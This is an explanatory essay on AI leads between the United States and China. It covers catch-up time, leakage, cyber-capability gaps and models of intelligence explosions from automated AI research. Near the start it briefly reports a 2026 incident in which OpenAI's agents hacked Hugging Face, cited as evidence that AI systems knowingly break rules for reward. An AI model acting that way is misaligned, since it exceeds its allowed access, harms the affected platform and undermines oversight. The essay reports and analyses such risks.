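# Gaining a Lead in AI: Racing Ahead, Slowing Rivals, and the Risks of Each

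## Why developers and states want a lead in AI

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national strength. The capability margin is the distance between the developer or country in front, the leader, and the next one behind it, the follower. The margin can be expressed as a difference in ability, such as a gap in test scores, or as a length of time, called the lead. The lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower reaches in September the level the leader reached in January, the lead is eight months.

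Catch-up time, by contrast, is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing. A follower short of chips might need a year to cover those eight months of progress, while one able to copy the leader's methods might need three months. Catch-up time matters to anyone who wants a lead in order to pause, because it determines how long the pause can last.

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through a network of connected units and repeatedly adjusting the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model weights. Training a model, testing it and running it for customers all take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of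 millions of dollars. But the weights are data, so anyone who has a copy can run the model without paying for the training. A rival without the weights can still get part of the benefit through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Theft of the weights, distillation, publication and hiring are all forms of leakage, the passing of the leader's advances to the follower.

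An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Smaller failures have already occurred. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

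The largest lead discussed is a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an advantage large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". People who think a lead of months could grow into such an advantage usually expect an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI ability as AI systems build better AI systems.

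### The commercial reason

The most obvious motive is profit. A developer with the best model can sell something nobody else has, at least for a while. It is less clear whether being first pays for long. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that it probably does not. AI products have few network effects (unlike a telephone, a chatbot is hardly more useful when other people have one), and customers often switch between models based on cost and convenience.

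At the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled the conditions under which an early lead fades or compounds. The model follows two economies and the gaps between them. Write $x$ for the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and $z$ for its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI. In simplified form, with enough hardware on both sides and the constant terms left out, the gaps change like this:

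$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -px + bz \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = cx - qz$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, for instance through imitation. $b$ is the extent to which wide use improves the technology by generating data and experience, and $c$ is the extent to which better technology widens use. The gaps grow when $bc$ is larger than $pq$. Suppose each gap alone would close at 20% a year. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.3, the two gaps end up growing at about 10% a year; if both are 0.1, they shrink. So a lead can compound even while knowledge leaks to the follower, if the feedback between quality and use is strong enough. If AI speeds up AI research enough, $p$ becomes negative and the gap in quality widens even without feedback from use.

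Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions, using a model that includes hardware limits and investment, and found that a lead could either fade or keep growing. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. It therefore estimates the economic value of a lead only if the technology works as intended, and whether it will is the point most in dispute.

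### Military and political power

Governments want a lead in AI mainly for power over their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, one of the two essays that Mateusz credits with doing most to spread the idea of a race with China. Aschenbrenner used the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and it was well dug in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, in which case a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would roughly match the coalition's, but a lead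 of one year would equal only about ten years of normal progress.

There are several places to get off this train of thought. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
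- Trying remains its best option even after rivals react.

One can accept the first two and reject the rest. Mateusz doubts the third, pointing out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. A large military advantage is not necessarily decisive, and a failed bid for a decisive one could leave both sides in something like the nuclear stand-off.

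American politics now largely ignores these distinctions. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

The most specific statement of aims from a developer is *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in May 2026. It calls for the United States and its allies to lead China by 12 to 24 months. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time to be "at least several months". The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the favourable one, China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese developers trail by only a few months, and China gains the advantage anyway by adopting slightly weaker AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

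Anthropic's political argument is that the countries where the most capable systems first appear will shape the rules for everyone. Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and AI could remove that limit. The military argument depends on timing, because a state could deploy a new capability within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

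To get the lead, Anthropic asks the US government to tighten controls on chips, to act against large-scale distillation by Chinese companies and make clear that it is illegal, and to promote exports of American AI. These measures would also help Anthropic's business, since Chinese developers compete with it on price and it sells American AI. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the company is not a neutral judge of how large a lead is needed. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, goes further and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

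Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, citing tens of billions of dollars in state funding for AI and semiconductors. But Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. These descriptions are compatible, because a government can want strong AI industries and useful military applications without seeking world domination, which is roughly how Mateusz reads China's record. The case for an urgent American sprint is much weaker if China is that kind of rival, and a sprint might prompt China to start racing to superintelligence.

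### Time for safety work

People worried about misalignment are most persuaded by the remaining reason, which is that a lead gives a developer time to make its systems safe. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that only a "healthy lead" would give democracies a "margin of error" during the most dangerous period. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, the leading developer might need to stop for six months to check that its systems were trustworthy, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A developer with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead. With a two-month lead, a six-month stop would let the rival overtake it, so Aschenbrenner expected that nobody would stop.

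Anthropic makes a milder version of the argument. It says that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that who leads matters because safety practices differ, and reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

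The safety argument for a lead holds only if the leader actually uses the lead to slow down for safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, whereas a leader that slows down for safety would normally see its lead shrink. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, a proposal that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines. The commercial and military reasons for wanting a lead discourage slowing down, since revenue and military advantage both come from staying as far ahead as possible.

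A longer lead may also make the follower less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Laboratory managers may behave differently from people playing a game. If they behave similarly, though, any extra caution that a lead allows the leader would be partly offset by reduced caution in the laboratory behind.

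### The levers and who can pull them

A lead grows when the leader advances faster than the follower, which advances both through its own research and through what leaks to it. Suppose that in a year the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress, while the follower makes 7 through its own research and 5 through leakage. The lead then stays the same. To widen it, the leader has to speed up its own progress, slow the follower's research, or reduce leakage.

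| Lever | What a company can do | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one's own speed | Invest in compute and researchers; use its own AI for research | Fund projects; ease the building of power plants and data centres; loosen regulation |
| Reduce leakage | Publish less; guard weights and methods; block accounts that distil its models | Prosecute theft; outlaw distillation; share intelligence about spies |
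| Reduce the rival's own speed | Decline to sell to the rival; lobby for controls and rules | Impose export controls; regulate developers under its jurisdiction; sabotage foreign projects |

Companies and states differ most in the bottom row. A company can keep its own products from a rival, but only a state can impose export controls that stop a chip maker from selling to that rival. A company that broke into a competitor's data centre to ruin a training run would be committing a crime, while a state that did this to a foreign project might have authority under its own law but would risk retaliation. Companies can still use persuasion, as Anthropic does in its paper. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, did so too when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

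The ways of gaining a lead also interfere with one another. A leader that speeds up its own progress gives the follower more advances to copy, so unless it also reduces leakage, the follower gets part of the benefit.

### The objection that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson think this interference is strong enough to invalidate the idea of a race. Their main example is o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers had long speculated that letting a model compute for longer when in use would give it new abilities. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. No amount of security could have kept competitors from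 learning that the approach worked unless OpenAI had withheld the model from customers.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a race needs a finish line, as the contest to land on the Moon had. They say military competition has none unless the winner uses a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable the loser, and they ask politicians who want that to say so openly. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society (in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*) also questions whether the first to cross a line wins a permanent advantage. Anthropic itself concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage.

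Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. A few countries have led in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those technologies depend on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can write down. Arbel and Tokson also say an American lead in AI is worth having, but no more than a lead in other industries, and that it does not justify suspending ordinary regulation. Defenders of racing can cite the lasting leads, since AI also depends on chips, data centres and electricity. Sytsma writes in a newsletter piece on *Decisive Economic Advantage* that efficiency gains that let a follower match the leader's models "certainly do not close infrastructure gaps". How long a lead in AI lasts therefore depends largely on whether the advantage that matters lies in ideas, which spread quickly, or in equipment.

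Katja Grace's objection to racing would apply even if nothing leaked. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes whether people are racing from whether racing serves them. Chess champions can play chess as hard as they like, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. Grace compares the AI race to several cities, each straining to drag a giant wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can drag in theirs. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling does not give a city reason to want the biggest horse in its own square.

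Grace cares about the distinction because two common justifications for racing depend on it. One is that winning matters so much that a developer may do serious harm to other people. The other is that rivals are bound to race, so trying to coordinate with them is pointless. Both require going fast to be the best selfish strategy, and it isn't if the AI would harm the winner too.

Advocates of a lead can reply that a developer far ahead of its rivals has time to inspect an AI system for hidden dangers before deploying it, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner meant by cashing in a lead. A developer that merely refuses to deploy such a system is not protected if a rival deploys one. Whether the reply works depends on how well anyone can inspect these systems, and on whether rivals would wait if asked.

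## How large the lead is and how quickly a rival could close it

Estimates from 2026 put the follower anywhere from about two to ten months behind the leader. They differ in large part because the researchers compared different things.

### From test scores to months

Most estimates of the lead start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for AI models, or from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Researchers then measure the lead as the time between the follower's best model and the leader's first model that scored as well. The follower is usually an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The leader's models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is also a rough measure of the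 gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at about three months as of December 3, 2026, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. Counting to that date, the company was only 52 days behind.

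Release dates don't show how long each developer had its model before releasing it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the leader keeps its models in-house for four months and the follower for one, a three-month gap between releases means a six-month lead.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index of general ability, gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months before. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score was 148 to 159, so the model could have been anywhere from more than eight months behind to about level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Some of this error probably cancels out when models are compared, since they take many of the same tests. Still, I would treat a difference of one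 month between two estimates as noise.

The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Old tests stop showing the gap once every model scores close to full marks, so the research firm SemiAnalysis divides the years since 2022 into eras and uses different benchmarks for each.

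Trends in the gap are even less certain than single estimates of it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at nearly ten months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The 17-benchmark comparison finds that it was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. One release can cut the lag by months, so a trend line fitted to a handful of models shows little about where the gap is heading.

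### Hacking ability

A country that is close behind in general AI ability can be further behind in a skill that matters militarily. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with frontier models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. This suggests that open models fall further behind on long tasks, though AISI gives the network test less weight because it has few such networks.

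AISI's range of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that the lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range. The gap had not necessarily grown, since the tests were different. Closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April, and AISI had warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match it. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap has "broadly held".

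When progress is fast, a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that its successor could build complete cyberattacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has a commercial interest in presenting open-weight rivals as dangerous.

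None of these scores accounts for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid about $15 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 for GLM-5.2. A buyer with a fixed budget might therefore get more from the model that is behind.

### The estimates side by side

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead over China at "about 4-8 months". This is a rough judgement by a group that forecasts AI development and wants to slow it down. A long lead supports the group's argument that the United States has room to slow down.

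| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | China and the United States, by judgement | 4 to 8 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |

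A national lead of around six months is compatible with all of these if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. If they don't, the evidence on general ability better supports a lead of three or four months.

### Gaps between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In spring 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. These scores span about three points, compared with an average gap of eight points between open and closed models, and the uncertainty around each score is wider than that span.

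The ranking also changes quickly. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 points, closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That put Anthropic's best model 8 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, the same lead that closed models had over open ones in the spring.

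Not every American company is ahead of every Chinese one. Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed model, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These small gaps limit what one company can do with a national lead. If it paused, its American competitors would soon overtake it, no matter how far behind China was. Only a government or an agreement among the companies could make them all pause together.

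### A simple model of catching up

Catch-up time depends not only on the lead but also on how much of the follower's progress is its own. Suppose the leader advances at pace $u$ and the follower's own research advances at pace $a$. Each month the follower also gains a share $\delta$ of the gap $G$ through leakage. The gap then changes like this:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = u - a - \delta G$$

A wider gap leaves more to copy, so leakage increases until the follower moves as fast as the leader. The gap then settles at

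$$G^* = \frac{u-a}{\delta}$$

If the leader now halts, $u$ drops to zero and the gap starts to close. It closes quickly at first and then more slowly, because less and less remains to copy. With $u$ standing for the leader's pace before the halt, the follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{u}{a}$$

Suppose the leader makes one unit of progress a month, the follower makes half a unit by itself, and a tenth of the gap leaks to the follower each month. The gap settles at 5 units, or a five-month lead, and catch-up takes 6.9 months. These numbers are invented to show how the model behaves. The last column of the table below also uses an invented assumption, that a dangerous level of ability lies 24 units ahead.

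| Change | Settled gap | Lead in months | Catch-up time just after the change | Catch-up time once the gap has settled | Months until the leader reaches the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 24 |
| Leader's pace doubles | 15 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 12 |
| Follower's own pace halves | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 24 |
| Leakage rate halves | 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 13.9 | 24 |

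All three changes eventually double the catch-up time to 13.9 months. Doubling the leader's pace is the only one that brings the dangerous level sooner, in 12 months instead of 24. It is also the slowest to lengthen the catch-up time, because the leader has to build up the larger gap first. Halving the follower's own pace lengthens the catch-up time immediately, from 6.9 months to 11.

### Would China need a year?

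The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of new ones.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), works out what this estimate implies. If the paces are constant and catch-up takes 12 months, an eight-month lead means that 58% of the follower's progress comes from leakage. The share is 80% for a six-month lead and 94% for a four-month lead. Gan's full model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research, gives 81% for a six-month lead. Gan took both the six months and the year from the AI Futures Project and calculated the leakage needed to fit them, so the result does not confirm the group's estimate. Nobody has measured the share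 directly.

Differences in compute give a rough check on the catch-up time. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with about a seventh of the leader's compute would move at 37% of the leader's pace if it worked alone. With a six-month lead, the simple model gives a catch-up time of about nine and a half months. The estimate is crude because the national totals include chips used to serve customers, but it suggests that a year is somewhat high.

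Gan also varied the share of leakage while keeping the lead at six months. As the share falls from 81% to 41%, catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in 6 months, or in 4.4 if it also has as much compute as the leader. A six-month lead can therefore allow a pause of between 4.4 and 12 months.

Policy has smaller effects in Gan's model than in the worked example, mainly because Gan starts every case from the same six-month lead, while the gap has time to widen in the example. In Gan's model, halving the leakage rate lengthens catch-up from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

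A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader could do this by using under 1% of its compute for research, compared with 50% at full speed. The gap would still shrink, leaving less time for a complete halt later. The 1% figure is so low only because Gan's follower does so little research of its own.

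### What the model leaves out

Progress comes in jumps. In the worked example, a breakthrough worth five months of progress would immediately double the leader's gap, but the leader would lose half of that added lead within seven months. Some breakthroughs spread much faster, as OpenAI's reasoning models did, and the follower may make the next breakthrough itself.

A country's compute can also keep growing during a pause. Gan considers a case in which both countries stop and the follower then secretly restarts. The visible gap in ability stays the same during the pause, but the follower gains chips, so it could catch up faster after a later restart. It would need 12 months if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

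If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same number of months also becomes a larger lead in capability. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it makes half of that progress in the last three months. A follower six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished, although its lag would still be six months.

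Governments and companies also act on estimates of the gap that can be wrong. A leader that trusts the one-year estimate and pauses for a year would lose its lead after six months if the follower were keeping pace through its own research. A leader that underestimates its lead might skip safety work it had time for. Secrecy makes both mistakes more likely, because rivals see only the models a company releases.

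Accurate information about the gap can be dangerous too. Gan cites a 2024 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues of how rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects their choice between speed and safety. A follower that learns it is far behind may take more risks, as the participants in the simulated race did, and two rivals that learn they are level may both neglect safety to get ahead. But a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to overtake it may rush in a way that accurate figures would have prevented. Whether publishing the size of the gap makes a race safer therefore depends on how large the gap is and on what each side believed before.

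## Racing ahead by automating AI research

The most direct way to lengthen a lead is to advance faster, and the leading developers are trying to do that by automating AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. A company with enough compute can pursue automated research without government help.

An intelligence explosion would come from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. The first developer to enter one could pull far ahead of its rivals in capability. But its lead in months would not necessarily grow, and that lead limits how long it could pause before rivals catch up.

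### How the loop works

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, divide AI research into two skills. One is software engineering. The other is research taste, which means choosing the experiments worth running. In a developer that automates both, the loop runs like this:

1. AI models write the code for experiments, run them and fix what breaks.
2. The developer tests more ideas each month, so it finds more improvements to its algorithms, data and training methods.
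3. Those improvements go into the next model.
4. The next model works faster and handles tasks that its predecessor left to people, so the following round takes less human labour.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because a developer can put a better model to work on AI research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which all sell AI.

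The paper also estimates how much labour AI could supply. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that no compute is used to serve customers. Twenty million researchers would also duplicate a lot of each other's work.

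This labour could arrive suddenly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. AI's growth barely affects the combined research effort while AI does a small share of the work, but once AI contributes about as much as humans do, the combined effort starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

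### The condition for acceleration

Adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. An intelligence explosion driven by software can happen only if each improvement adds research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder.

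Economists express this with a number called $r$, the returns to research effort. With hardware fixed, $r$ is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When a developer doubles its software efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If $r$ is 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. Each doubling comes sooner than the one before if $r$ is above 1, and later if it is below 1.

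Chan and colleagues derive the condition from a standard model of innovation. Write $A$ for the quality of the software and $E$ for the amount of research labour:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much extra labour speeds up research, and $\beta$ is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $E$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate of software quality is then

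$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Growth speeds up as $A$ rises if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as saying that $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

Small differences in $r$ matter a great deal. The table below sets $\beta$ to 1 and starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate Chan and colleagues use for current software progress.

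| $r$ | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for software to become 32 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.3 months | 36 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.4 | 1.5 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 9 days | 9 months |

The main estimates come from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, which used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for two of the three subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

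The three sets of central estimates give an average $r$ of about 1.4. At that value, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months of full automation. But software would have to become roughly 360 times as good while $r$ stayed at 1.4. Eventually $r$ must fall below 1, because there are physical limits to what a chip can do, and nobody knows how far off those limits are.

The estimates of $r$ could be too high or too low. They come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make the true $r$ lower. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise $r$. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour crudely, by counting people who had published papers in each subfield.

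In a 2025 analysis that Sytsma draws on, Eth and Davidson wrote that fully automating AI research could plausibly make software progress three to six times as fast, cutting its doubling time from six months to one or two months.

### What could hold it back

Compute for experiments is probably the most serious constraint. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers may have to test ideas at close to full scale. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Wu suggesting that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't solve this, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion. The constraint loosens if small experiments can predict large-scale results, but the available data don't settle whether they can.

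Work that AI can't do may also limit the pace. Suppose AI does 70% of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 3.3 times as fast, and improving the automated part can't make it any faster. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end of automation, which makes it hard to foresee from partial automation. Some evidence suggests that AI is acquiring research taste as well as engineering skill. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. But this was only one problem, and it had a clear measure of success.

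Some steps in AI research take time no matter how much labour is available. Training runs can last three months or more. A developer that can't shorten them gets at most four new models a year, however many AI researchers it has. Its progress would then accelerate only if each model were a bigger improvement than the last. Toby Ord's 2026 paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* analyses mathematically the effect of the time between rounds of improvement. Developers can partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training.

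Data may limit some abilities more than others. AI agents can quickly test whether a change to a training method helps, but in biology they would have to wait for laboratory results. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce a large lead in programming and hacking while other fields moved much more slowly.

### What the loop does to a lead

Consider two identical developers, one six months behind the other, with no leakage between them. The ability of the leader's AI after $t$ months is

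$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1 - t/24}$$

This is an explosion with an $r$ of 2 (if $\beta$ is 1). The formula goes to infinity at month 24, so it can only describe the period before some limit slows growth. The follower goes through the same stages six months later.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times | 6 months |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times | 6 months |
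| 22 | 12 | 3 | 4 times | 6 months |
| 23 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 times | 6 months |

The lead stays at six months, but the amount of progress made in six months grows. This wouldn't happen under plain exponential growth, where an advantage of 1.25 times at the start would still be 1.25 times at month 23.

So an intelligence explosion helps a leader that wants power more than it helps one that wants a pause. If the leader stopped at month 23 to check its systems, the follower would catch up six months later, the same gap as if the leader had stopped at month 0. The leader would have better AI to help with the checking, but also far more capable systems to check and a greater risk of losing control of them.

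The advantage also disappears once progress levels off. Suppose ability can't go above 100. The leader reaches that limit shortly before month 24, when it is 26 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches it six months later, having come within a factor of two of the leader only a week earlier. The leader would have a large advantage for nearly six months and then lose it, unless it had used the time to hold the follower back.

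The lead in months grows if the leader also gets through each stage of research faster than the follower, for example if the follower has less compute and moves at half the leader's pace.

| Month | Leader's advantage | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 times | 6 months |
| 18 | 3.5 times | 15 months |
| 22 | 9.5 times | 17 months |
| 23 | 18.5 times | 17.5 months |

Automation makes this case more likely because it turns compute into research labour. Today a developer with few chips can make up for some of the shortage by hiring good researchers. When AI does the research, a developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which compute alone limits the pace. The American advantage in chips would then matter much more than it does now.

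Compute can also help the follower. If chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, the follower will have more of them at each stage than the leader had there six months earlier, and the lead will shrink.

Automating AI research lengthens a lead only to the extent that the follower can't match the automation. In the catch-up model, doubling the leader's pace eventually raises a five-month lead to 7.5 months. If the follower's own pace also doubles, the lead settles at five months again.

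### How much AI speeds up research now

Developers publish many figures on how much their staff use AI. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every working day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot.

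Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* adds that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A more informative measure is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

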